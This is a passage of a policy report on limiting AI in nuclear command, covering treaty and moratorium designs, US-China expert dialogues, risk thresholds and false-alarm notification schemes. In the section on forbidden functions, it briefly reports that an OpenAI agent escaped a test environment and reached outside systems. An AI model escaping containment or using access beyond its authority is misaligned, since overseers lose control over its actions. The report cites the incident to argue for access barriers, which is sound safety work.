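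Some campaigners doubt that any limit on AI would be enough. Parke (2023), who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that governments cannot eliminate the risks of new technology through regulation and should join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

### Four designs compared

| Design | First members | Likely speed | Legal force | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
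| P5 joint statement | China, France, Russia, the UK and the US | Fast once all five agree | Political only | Indefinite, but any of the five can abandon it |
| Moratorium on AI in launch decisions | Any willing nuclear-armed state | Immediate once declared | Political, unless a state also passes a law | Until a set date or condition, or until a state ends it |
| Protocol to an arms agreement | Russia and the US, or China and the US | Years, because the main agreement does not exist | Binding after ratification | Usually as long as the main agreement |
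| Stand-alone treaty | Any state | Years | Binding on states that ratify it | Usually indefinite, with a right to withdraw |

The most detailed plan for a P5 statement is the Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, wrote it with Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, after three years of unofficial talks among experts from the five countries. The five governments would commit to keeping humans responsible for nuclear decisions and for the systems that support and communicate them. Their leaders could issue a short statement first and have officials work out the details, or officials could do the preparatory work first in the regular P5 meetings. The UN Security Council could then endorse the statement, and the other nuclear-armed states could join later.

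The institute considered this achievable because the five had already made such statements individually or in small groups. That somewhat overstated Russia's position in early 2025, but it is less of an overstatement now. In its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, which Kimball quotes, Russia said that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. This describes Russian practice but does not commit Russia to continuing it. The United States repeated at the same conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. A joint statement on the final decision to launch therefore looks feasible, but one that covers decision support would commit China and Russia to more than either has publicly accepted.

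Security Council endorsement would not necessarily make the statement binding. In 1995 the five promised, with various conditions, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT. The Council merely took note of their promises "with appreciation" in resolution 984. The Council could impose a legal duty this time, but only if none of the five vetoed it.

A moratorium could start with fewer states. *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?*, from the think tank RSIS, describes the 2024 affirmation by Biden and Xi as a form of moratorium. That stretches the term, because the leaders named no activity that either country would stop.

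Alice Saltini, then at the European Leadership Network, made a more definite proposal in 2023. She wanted all nine nuclear-armed states to stop integrating neural networks, the most common kind of learned model, into nuclear command systems, with the P5 beginning the discussions. They could keep older software based on fixed rules. The halt would last until governments agreed on robust criteria for using the networks, or until the networks became substantially easier to interpret and more reliable. She set no threshold for the second condition and named no one to judge it, so a government could easily claim to have met it.

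The halt Saltini proposed would also be harder to apply now than in 2023. A ban on new integration would not remove models already in use, and in March 2026 Strategic Command described AI as "integral" to its mission. Negotiators would have to either let states keep the systems they had, which would reward those that moved first, or require states to remove software they may not admit to having.

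Her precedent is the 1992 US moratorium on nuclear tests, which led scientists to rely more on simulations and helped build American support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The moratorium began as a nine-month halt that Congress wrote into a spending law. Section 1647 of the Senate committee's defense bill could serve the same purpose if Congress enacts it. The president could then announce that the United States had banned AI launch decisions by law and invite China and Russia to do the same. But this ban would be harder to verify than the test moratorium, because seismic stations can detect a nuclear test from another continent, while foreign governments cannot see a software update.

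The protocol is the least developed design. An article in Lawfare suggests that talks among China, Russia and the United States could lead to a treaty banning nuclear weapons that a human operator does not fully control. Kimball would begin with a freeze on the number of strategic launchers: fewer than 800 each for Russia and the United States, about 550 for China and about 96 for France and the United Kingdom combined. He thinks a freeze would improve the conditions for talks on other risks, including AI. If the freeze became a formal agreement, negotiators could attach a protocol on launch decisions to it.

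A protocol would suit Russia, which could trade a concession on AI for one on missile defense, but it would suit China much less, because China has refused to negotiate about its arsenal. It would also be slow, since in the United States it would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Even a short protocol that cut each side's permitted defense sites from two to one under the existing Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took from July 1974 to May 1976 to enter into force.

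A stand-alone treaty would probably take effect sooner if fewer nuclear-armed states had to ratify it first. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons entered into force in less than four years because it needed only 50 ratifications, and none had to come from a nuclear-armed state. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries, including all nine that now have nuclear weapons. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. A treaty on AI in nuclear command could enter into force once two or three nuclear-armed states had ratified it. That would bind a few relevant governments early and leave the others free to join, though each might prefer to wait for its rivals.

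### Whether a moratorium would cost little

The main argument for a moratorium is that states would be giving up something they say they do not want, which is largely true of a machine that decides to launch. The United States and Britain would not have to cancel any program they have acknowledged. They would gain some protection against a future government reversing its position, or against an upgrade that gradually gave software the final decision.

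A promise that requires little sacrifice when it is made can become valuable later. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, where military planners saw little use for them. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Because of the treaty, the United States could object that putting it in orbit would be illegal as well as dangerous.

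A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would give up more by promising not to automate nuclear launch. Russia has its Perimeter system, and North Korea has a law on an "automatic" nuclear response. Such governments may want to keep the option of automatic retaliation, or at least keep their enemies uncertain about it. The argument that states would give up little is therefore least convincing for the states where an automated launch system is most plausible.

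Official pledges about launch decisions are not evidence that governments would readily accept a broader moratorium. Saltini's version would halt work on warning and decision support, which commanders openly want. The British government worried that a ban could become too broad when it refused to define autonomous weapons. It warned that campaigners might use any definition to argue for a ban, which could then cover systems that never acted autonomously in practice.

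### Useful tools, cheating and advice

A broad halt could keep useful warning tools out of service. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. When the House of Lords debated its committee's report in April 2024, a speaker arguing for the prohibition conceded that machine learning could improve the detection of attacks (Parallel Parliament, 2024). Saltini herself later accepted in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that cautious integration could improve intelligence collection, though she still considered the risks grave.

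A moratorium could allow testing outside the live system. A military could run a new model on the same sensor data as its existing software, without showing the results to the officers on duty, and count how often the model was wrong. The results would help in deciding whether to end or extend the moratorium, although they would not show how the model handled a real attack.

Cheating is a more serious problem for a broad halt than for a narrow one. A state that secretly built a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself would gain little deterrence, since a threat deters only those who know about it. Rivals that complied with the halt would have given up nothing they wanted. But a state that secretly kept improving its warning and targeting software could gain a real advantage over one that stopped.

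A state that cheats could also gain diplomatic credit. After the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019, Russia proposed a moratorium on deploying such missiles in Europe. NATO rejected the offer because it believed that Russia had already deployed them. In its reply to the Lords, the British government gave a similar warning about autonomous weapons, saying that adversaries would use "international pressure and legal instruments" to constrain others while pursuing unsafe systems themselves. This is a good reason to write a moratorium that ends if another party breaks it, but a weaker reason to refuse a ban on letting machines make launch decisions, since the government says it would not allow that anyway.

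A ban limited to AI control of nuclear weapons would not cover the software that advises leaders. A War on the Rocks commentary argues that preventing AI from taking control of the weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. Chaudhry and Klein (2023) explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, written for the Future of Life Institute. Leaders are prone to automation bias, and rival systems could react to each other's moves and escalate a crisis faster than anyone could check. Chaudhry and Klein therefore recommended human control at each step of the process, with a ban or very strict limits on AI in the most dangerous military decisions.

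Governments could combine a ban on machine launch decisions with conditions on the use of AI for advice. The Future of Life Institute's framework would require a second source of information wherever machine-learning models contribute to warning or decision support. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), adds that leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge it and have time to disregard it. He would start with confidence-building measures because a treaty will take time. A moratorium on machine launch decisions could also come first, but governments might then treat the matter as closed. To prevent that, they could give it a fixed term and make renewal depend on talks about AI in warning and advice.

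## Unofficial dialogues and expert recommendations

Experts outside government have written much of the detailed advice on limiting AI in nuclear command. Some also meet counterparts from rival countries in unofficial dialogues, where they can test ideas that serving officials might hesitate to raise. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such dialogue on military AI since 2019. Some participants credit it with the sentence on human control that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima in November 2024, but the dates suggest it played a supporting role at most.

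### How an unofficial dialogue works

Participants in a Track II dialogue are mostly scholars, former officials and retired officers, and none of them speaks for a government. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials, but only in a private capacity. A university or think tank usually convenes the meetings, a foundation or government pays for them, and each side chooses its own team. The ideal participant knows the subject well and still has contacts in government.

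Track 1.5 talks can have very close ties to government. Roberts (2020) edited *Taking Stock*, a review of the US-Chinese Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons, for a research center at Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American warheads.

Privacy lets participants explore a compromise without committing anyone to it. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and can adopt all of an idea, adopt part of it or ignore it. Participants share their findings by briefing officials and publishing papers, and some later return to government. Edelman argued that officials need this help because they rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of one problem.

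### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the dialogue grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Brookings approached the center's head, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the two teams first met in Beijing that October. By June 2026 they had held 14 rounds. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropy of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, funded the dialogue.

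John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, helped lead the early rounds with Fu. Colin Kahl, undersecretary of defense for policy under Biden, later headed the American team. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who also meet among themselves.

The teams kept the talks secret for more than a year. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, considered these memos especially valuable. If each side believed the other did not understand the dangers, both would have a reason to cut corners on safety and deploy their systems first.

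Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at the Hoover Institution, wrote fictional crises for the teams to discuss. She did not say which country had caused the accident, so that nobody had to defend their own side. Some of the earliest scenarios involved AI and nuclear use. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team in games about accidental escalation. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

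The teams also compiled a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024, that lists each government's definitions side by side without trying to merge them. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the two sides still had no mutually agreed glossary, and that "meaningful human control" did not appear among the American terms. The glossary therefore helps negotiators see where the two governments differ, but it does not settle what either would have to do.

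Participants' proposals on nuclear command became more specific after the Lima statement. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection of essays led by Sisson, Kahl suggested adding a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command network. This would address a danger that the Lima statement does not cover. But a pledge limited to AI would still allow human hackers to attack the same network, and the victim might be unable to tell whether AI or humans were responsible.

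In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Tsinghua researcher Sun Chenghao called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He wanted China and the United States to break nuclear systems down into steps, assess the risk at each step and agree on red lines. He suggested they could also persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, proposing to stop AI from starting conventional attacks on nuclear weapons too. It cites the Cuban missile crisis, when most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes on Soviet missile sites.

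### Whether the dialogue shaped the Lima statement

Kahl told the Brookings audience in January 2025 that the two teams had found they agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions, and that Biden and Xi had then endorsed the principle. At the same event, Forrest traced the progress to the glossary. The commentary on unchecked AI makes the strongest claim, that five years of Track II discussions laid "the groundwork" for the leaders' decision.

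| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 to October 2020 | The dialogue holds its first three rounds |
| 2021 | A US commission recommends a public pledge that only humans will authorize nuclear use |
| October 2022 | The US Nuclear Posture Review includes the "human in the loop" pledge |
| By November 2023 | American and Chinese officials are negotiating a joint sentence |
| April 2024 | Brookings announces that both teams agree on human control of the final nuclear decision |
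| August 2024 | The teams publish their glossary |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirm human control in Lima |

As far as the public record shows, the American policy did not come from the dialogue. Fu and Allen (2020) described the first three rounds in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*. The teams had discussed off-limits targets, human oversight, training data and international norms, but Fu and Allen reported no proposal on nuclear command.

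Two former officials describe a different origin in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, who had worked for the US commission, said he suggested a pledge on nuclear decisions at the White House in mid-2021 and Pentagon colleagues found the idea odd. It got into the posture review partly because they had more important things to argue about. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, said the administration then worked for about two years to get a similar statement from China.

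Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives a similar account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), where he wrote that the sentence took "more than a year of negotiation". The talks must therefore have started well before the glossary came out, so Forrest's explanation cannot be the main one. Sullivan called Track II discussions valuable but did not credit them with producing the sentence.

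Ideas also moved from government into the dialogue. Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy when the department wrote the 2022 review, joined the talks after leaving office and probably brought the American position with him.

The dialogue may have helped more on the Chinese side. In April 2024 Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams wanted humans to control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". China had not yet publicly accepted such a rule with the United States, so American negotiators learned that well-connected Chinese experts could support one. The wording is also closer to the Lima sentence than to the American pledge, which covers "informing" a decision. However, the US commission had used similarly narrow wording in 2021, and two rivals would naturally settle on the narrower version anyway.

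Sullivan said that Chinese officials distrusted American risk-reduction proposals and that a bilateral agreement would separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. Years of expert discussion might have eased the distrust but could have done little about the separation from Russia. Saying more would require evidence of how Chinese officials reached their decision.

### Functions that AI may never perform

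Expert bodies have proposed three ways to make the principle of human control more practical. Governments could list functions that AI may never perform, review each AI system before connecting it to nuclear command, or set a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch.

A SIPRI report recommends an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban would have to cover any platform that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, because a state could otherwise avoid it by calling its weapon conventional. For the report, Su and colleagues compared official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing from the nuclear-armed states. The German foreign ministry funded the project and its workshops, including a two-day SIPRI meeting on priorities for AI and nuclear weapons.

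That extension closes a loophole, but it would make the ban much harder to accept. Several countries have missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and they may want AI to guide the conventional version. The ban would also raise the question of Russia's Poseidon, reportedly a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Su and colleagues do not think any autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet, so negotiators would have to decide whether a weapon counts as autonomous if a person launches it and it then finds its own way across an ocean.

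McGuire would also rule out fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because they would add little military value. But he and Vaddi expect less human control after the first nuclear decision. Vaddi imagined a president approving one strike option, and autonomous weapons already in the region then searching for their targets without further approval. A rule that covered only the initial decision would allow this.

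Pugwash, an international organization of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, gathered 20 specialists in Rome on July 13, 2026, the day before the Nobel laureates' assembly at Castel Gandolfo. They came from computer science, physics, law, geopolitics and industry. The summary in Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) includes the principle that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Its examples of practical measures are more unusual:

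- Technical interlocks, which block one step until another condition holds.
- Restrictions on "silent" software updates, which change a system without its operators knowing.
- Agreements not to attack nuclear command systems.

The restriction on updates deserves more attention. If a supplier can change a model overnight, officers may be relying on a version nobody has tested.

The European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based group of former officials and security experts, is working on a longer list of specific options with the Arms Control Association and a laboratory at Berkeley. The ELN's *Firebreaks* explains that scholars of AI policy and nuclear operations will prepare the list. The organizers consider the 2024 US statement on "positive human actions" necessary but insufficient. One option might resemble the proposal in Nikita Gryazin's commentary for the ELN. After an OpenAI agent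 recently escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems, Gryazin concluded that barriers should keep AI tools away from data and functions they have no authority to use. Engineers can inspect a network connection more easily than they can predict how a model will behave, so rules about access are probably the most practical part of any list.

### Review before adoption

A list of forbidden functions may miss a permitted tool that gradually becomes more influential. Some experts therefore want militaries to examine each system and how people use it. The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* (2024) is a guide for such reviews. It covers human and environmental factors and threats to stability between states, and gives officials a checklist of open-ended questions. It also recommends training, best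 practices and unilateral pledges. A government can start using the framework without negotiating with anyone, but the same government evaluates its own answers.

In a fail-safe review, a government examines how its nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The European Leadership Network, the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, the Grandview Institution in Beijing and two other networks endorsed fail-safe measures in February 2026. Their joint statement, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), identifies AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making as a growing danger.

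NTI interviewed experts and consulted its science and technology advisers. They worried that the United States was replacing Cold War weapons while commercial technology changed the conditions around them, and that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient" for nuclear security (NTI, 2025).

Su and colleagues want fail-safe reviews to cover technical failures in AI models and threats to information security. They also suggest safety standards for AI throughout the life of a nuclear weapon, and a way to shut down any model that poses an intolerable risk. A model that can be shut down would need a tested backup, because officers who turned off a warning model during a crisis would still have to find out whether missiles were coming.

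Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, would apply the review to every part of the decision process. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he worries that AI could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. This is the best argument for reviews, since a tool can mislead a president without performing any prohibited function. The main weakness of reviews is secrecy, because a government could approve every system it examined without its rivals or its public knowing how strict it had been.

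### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, then both at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, proposed a standard that did not depend on the technology. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), they suggested that China and the United States agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, for example a risk "under 1 in 10,000,000 per year".

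The idea comes from the regulation of American nuclear power plants. Regulators originally required specific safety features without calculating how likely an accident was. A 1975 study began estimating the probability of whole chains of failures, and by 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The commission explains this kind of rule with the example of a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver uses a rip cord or an automatic device.

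Saltini and Pan's figure is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but they offer it as an illustration and do not derive it or say whether it applies to each country or to the whole world. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a risk of exactly 1 in 10 million a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million a year, or about 1 in 11,000 over a century.

The historical record is too short to confirm a risk this low. Being 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch. The nine nuclear-armed states have operated their forces for roughly 500 years in total. Even if the risk had stayed constant, going that long without an accidental launch would only rule out a risk above about 1 in 170 a year.

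Saltini and Pan would instead use an event tree, which breaks an accident into steps and estimates the probability of each. They give the example of a model that hallucinates an attack, without attaching numbers. Suppose this happens once in ten years. Other sensors fail to correct the error 1 time in 1,000, officers then miss it 1 time in 100, and the president launches 1 time in 10. Multiplying these gives

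0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0000001,

which is exactly 1 in 10 million a year. But if the other sensors send their data through the same faulty model, they might fail to correct it 1 time in 10. The risk would then be 1 in 100,000, a hundred times higher. Analysts would also have to add the risks from every other way an accident could start.

Engineers can measure some of these probabilities. If a model made no errors in 3,000 independent, realistic tests, its error rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, but nobody can run that many realistic tests of a president who believes missiles are coming. Saltini and Pan admit that such methods are weak on human and organizational factors, which is why reactor regulators still require several layers of protection.

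Two participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue are more skeptical. Melanie Sisson wrote in the essays that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis caused by AI. Sun agreed, saying there is too little data on real failures of military AI. Their objection applies even more strongly to nuclear launches, because there have been no accidental launches from which to estimate a rate.

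The proposal also combines two goals that can conflict. Saltini and Pan want AI not to increase the risk of nuclear use, and they want the total risk to stay below a fixed limit. A state that used AI to cut its risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would meet the first goal but still exceed the limit. A state with a risk of 1 in a billion could let AI raise it tenfold and stay under the limit.

Comparing a command system with and without AI would be more realistic than proving an absolute number, because the same errors in the estimates would affect both versions and might partly cancel out. The comparison would also show engineers where two safeguards depend on the same model. However, a treaty limit based on the figure would depend on secret calculations by the governments it was meant to restrain.

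Saltini and Pan accept that countries may find the risk impossible to measure or too high to tolerate. They think trying to measure it would still be worthwhile because it would show that promises about human control are inadequate. A high estimate would show this, but a failure to produce any estimate would show only that governments do not know how safe their systems are.

### Authority, Russian participation and vague wording

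Schneider told the Brookings audience that nobody in the dialogue could speak directly for either country's military. Only people with access to current command systems can confirm what AI does in them, and they cannot discuss it with foreigners. Sullivan concluded that there is "no substitute" for talks between governments.

Governments and campaigners also help decide which questions experts study. The US State Department supported Saltini's 2023 research on the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, and the Future of Life Institute funded the expert roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). The experts are therefore more closely tied to policy debates than "unofficial" suggests, though this does not make their findings wrong.

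Russia is the most important gap. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks exclude it by design, and Su and colleagues relied partly on Western studies for the views of Russian experts. A SIPRI workshop in Stockholm brought together diplomats and experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states to work through three escalation scenarios, but SIPRI did not name the seven states in its announcement. The Future of Life Institute's talks included Russians, so participation is possible, but it has become riskier since the invasion of Ukraine. Russian law punishes people who take part in the work of foreign organizations that prosecutors have declared "undesirable", including several Western think tanks. Without Russians who know their country's system, the other experts can only guess which limits would affect Perimeter.

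Larger forums include more countries but spend less time on nuclear command. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, hosted the 2026 conference in Geneva where Edelman and Xiao presented their dialogue, but the conference covered AI and security in general. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands announced at the first REAIM summit, also has a broad scope, covering all of military AI.

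Experts from rival countries often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read differently. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed that AI weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The word "or" lets one side require the power to stop a weapon while the other requires only supervision. Sun wrote that nuclear command must have a human either in the loop or on the loop, though the second option is much weaker. He also warned that people nominally in control often do little more than approve what the machine has done.

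The Pugwash summary has a more demanding definition of human control, which requires decision-makers to understand the system, be able to challenge it, have independent assessments, and have enough time and authority to reject its advice. Pugwash warns readers not to treat the summary as a consensus statement. Organizers of future dialogues could test the definition by asking each participant whether, for example, a president with four minutes to decide and a single AI assessment is in control.

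## Transparency, notification and data exchange

Governments can exchange information about AI in nuclear command without first agreeing on what to prohibit. They could publish a list of functions that only people perform, compare safety tests, give notice of major changes and report false alarms. The United States and the Soviet Union began a similar exchange on missile launches and nuclear accidents in 1971, and much of it still operates between the United States and Russia. Launch notices work partly because the other side can watch the launch, but it can see much less of a software failure and would have to take more on trust.

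### Doctrine, definitions and safety standards

The easiest measure would be a public list of the functions reserved for humans. The UN General Assembly asked nuclear-weapon states for such policies in 2025 but did not suggest a format. A useful entry would specify the function, the official who performs it, what software may contribute and what happens if the software fails. For example, an entry could specify that a commander confirms whether an attack is under way, that a model may score the sensor data, and that the commander must also see readings the model has not processed. Foreign governments and the state's own legislators and crews could compare later statements with the list.

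The list would describe policy, which may differ from practice. Omissions could also mislead. If a government listed launch decisions and authentication but left out retargeting, a rival might conclude that software chose the targets.

A shared glossary would mainly help negotiators, translators and the duty officers who exchange messages in a crisis. The P5 and the Brookings-Tsinghua teams have each produced one, but two governments can adopt the same definition and apply it differently. Attaching a test case to each term, such as a system that launches after 60 seconds unless an officer objects, would expose such differences.

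Military testers could also exchange the standards a model must meet before it enters service: which sensor faults they simulate, which updates require a new test and when operators must switch the model off. They would keep the test data and results to themselves. Each side would learn how seriously the other takes failures and might copy its better ideas. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, set a precedent in 1962 when he publicly explained the principle of the coded locks that the United States was putting on nuclear weapons, without revealing their design. He did so partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar.

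Exchanges of performance data have gone further, but only under a binding treaty. START I, signed in 1991, gave each side access to the measurements that the other's missiles broadcast in test flights, including velocity, acceleration and guidance behavior (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, 2026). Those rules lapsed in 2009.

A good written standard does not prove that anyone follows it. Exact thresholds can also be sensitive, because a rival could use them to estimate how small an attack might go unnoticed. A state that accepts one false alarm a year probably sets its model to react to weaker signals than a state that accepts one a century.

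### The US-Soviet notices

The 1971 Accident Measures Agreement came out of the first talks on limiting strategic weapons. Under Article 2, each side must immediately report an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Article 3 requires the same notice when warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if this could create a risk of nuclear war. Article 4 requires advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond national territory toward the other party. Britain and France later made similar agreements with the Soviet Union, but these did not require notice of launches.

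Article 3 does not clearly cover a false alarm produced by AI. While officers believed the alarm, they would have an unidentified object to report. Once they knew it was a model error, a government could argue that there had been no object and no interference, and so nothing to explain. Article 5 allows either side to provide or request information about other unexplained nuclear incidents but does not require it. The two governments could resolve this with a short understanding that Article 3 includes false detections by software.

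In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where translators and experts send and receive notices at all hours. Each government runs its own center and controls what it transmits. The agreement, reproduced in a Conference on Disarmament document, lets the parties change the list of notices by mutual consent, so they could add AI incidents without negotiating a new treaty.

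The staff can also send messages that no agreement requires. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that these messages help prevent crises, although they concede the centers' contribution is hard to measure. They also value the routine exchanges, which kept a channel open after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and other contacts became rare. An officer who handles ordinary notices every week is also more likely to recognize an unusual one.

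A launch notice can be useful with little information. Under the 1988 launch agreement, the sender gives the planned date, launch area and impact area at least 24 hours before a test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay does not require another message. The sender must give the precise area for a launch from land but only a general area for a launch at sea, which avoids revealing the submarine's exact position. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruptions since the agreement took effect.

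A notice can still fail if it does not reach the people who need it. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the warning crews had not received the message.

| Arrangement | What the sides exchange | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 accident agreement | Immediate notice of nuclear accidents and certain warning events | In force |
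| 1987 risk reduction centers | Notices under several agreements, plus unscheduled messages | Operating |
| 1988 launch agreement | At least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests | In force |
| 1989 exercise agreement | 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise a year | In force |
| 2000 joint warning center | Live data on detected launches | Never opened |
| 2000 agreement on wider launch notices | Notice before and after missile and space launches | Never implemented |

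The State Department has confirmed that the 1988 and 1989 agreements do not depend on New START, so they remained in force when that treaty expired in February 2026. Russia's Foreign Ministry said in August 2026 that Russia still notifies the United States of launches on a reciprocal basis, according to the state broadcaster RT.

China and the United States have less to build on. They have had a hotline since 1998 but have no risk reduction centers and no formal agreement on launch notices.

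### Notice of changes to command systems

The 1989 exercise agreement is the closest precedent for announcing a major change in a command system. The United States and Russia each announce one large exercise involving heavy bombers every year, at least 14 days ahead (*Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, 1990). A notice about AI could state the month a new warning model will enter service, which human steps will change, and whether foreign observers may notice unusual radio traffic during testing. It would go to the rival's risk reduction center and from there to its warning officers, who would then be less likely to mistake a software test for preparations for war.

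Negotiators would struggle to define a "major" change. A new satellite obviously qualifies, but a routine model update may look minor and alter the system's behavior more. A better trigger for notification would be any change in what a person must do or see before forces move to higher readiness. Notification could still create false reassurance if a state reported a new model but not a later update to it.

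Timing is also a problem, because a warning system may be least reliable in the days around a changeover. A state could announce visible tests in advance but report the changeover only once the new system was working. That would protect the state during the risky period but leave any outage unexplained.

### A notice after a false alert

Suppose at 03:12 a model in State A reports four missiles rising from the North Pacific. At 03:15 a commander sends bomber crews to their aircraft. At 03:23 radar shows nothing where the missiles should be, so officers reject the warning, and at 03:25 the commander cancels the order. State B cannot see the model's error, but it may have intercepted the radio traffic or noticed activity at the bomber bases.

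Valery Yarynich, a former missile officer, recorded a similar incident in the Soviet Union, where the headquarters of the Rocket Forces once sent a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, while the others recognized the error.

State A could send the following notice at 03:30 through a risk reduction center or a hotline. It could also use the channel for AI incidents that China and the United States announced in September 2026, if military officers were on duty at both ends.

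| Field | What State A could write | Would it reveal secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | False missile warning, now resolved. This was not an exercise. | No |
| Time | Between 03:00 and 03:30 UTC | Exact times would, because they show how long officers took to find the error |
| What the system reported | Apparent ballistic missile launches at sea | The precise location might, because it indicates sensor coverage |
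| Suspected cause | Software error in a tool that supports warning officers. No sign of interference so far. | The detailed cause would, because an attacker might reproduce it |
| Sensors and model | Withheld | Yes |
| Change in readiness | Some bomber crews went to their aircraft. None took off. | Unit names and alert levels would |
| Human action | Officers rejected the warning after checking a second source. No launch order was issued. | Naming the second source would |
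| Present status | Crews are returning to normal duty and should finish by 04:00. | No |
| State of the warning system | Withheld until a backup is working | Yes, because it may show a temporary weakness |
| Follow-up | A duty officer is available on this line. A further report will follow within 30 days. | No |

In the notice, State A tells State B why the crews moved and that they are standing down. State B can check part of this by watching the bases. It has no quick way to confirm that software caused the alarm, and State A may not be sure either after half an hour. State A should therefore list the cause only as suspected, because if it gave a confident explanation that later proved wrong, State B would be less likely to believe the next notice.

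A government planning an attack could send the same text to explain away its preparations. State B should therefore treat the notice as a reason to look again and keep its own sensors on the bombers. A more likely problem is that State A sends no notice, because it might hope that nobody noticed. The duty to report should apply whenever a false warning changes the readiness of nuclear forces, because the other side is most likely to have seen something then. A duty to report every software error would produce hundreds of trivial notices and would probably encourage officers to classify errors as something else.

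The message also has to arrive in time. During the alarm, State A might want to ask whether State B had launched anything. Its officers would need a standard question, since a badly worded one could look like an accusation or an ultimatum.

### Joint exercises and shared warning data

Officers from both sides could practice these messages using a fictional command network. One team would receive a false alert, decide what to send and wait for a reply, while the other would see only the resulting activity and the message. Both would learn how long translation takes, which phrases cause alarm and whether the notice reaches the people watching the sensors. But officers who know a rival is watching may follow the rules more closely than they would at work. Their reaction times could also reveal real procedures, so the organizers should set artificial time limits.

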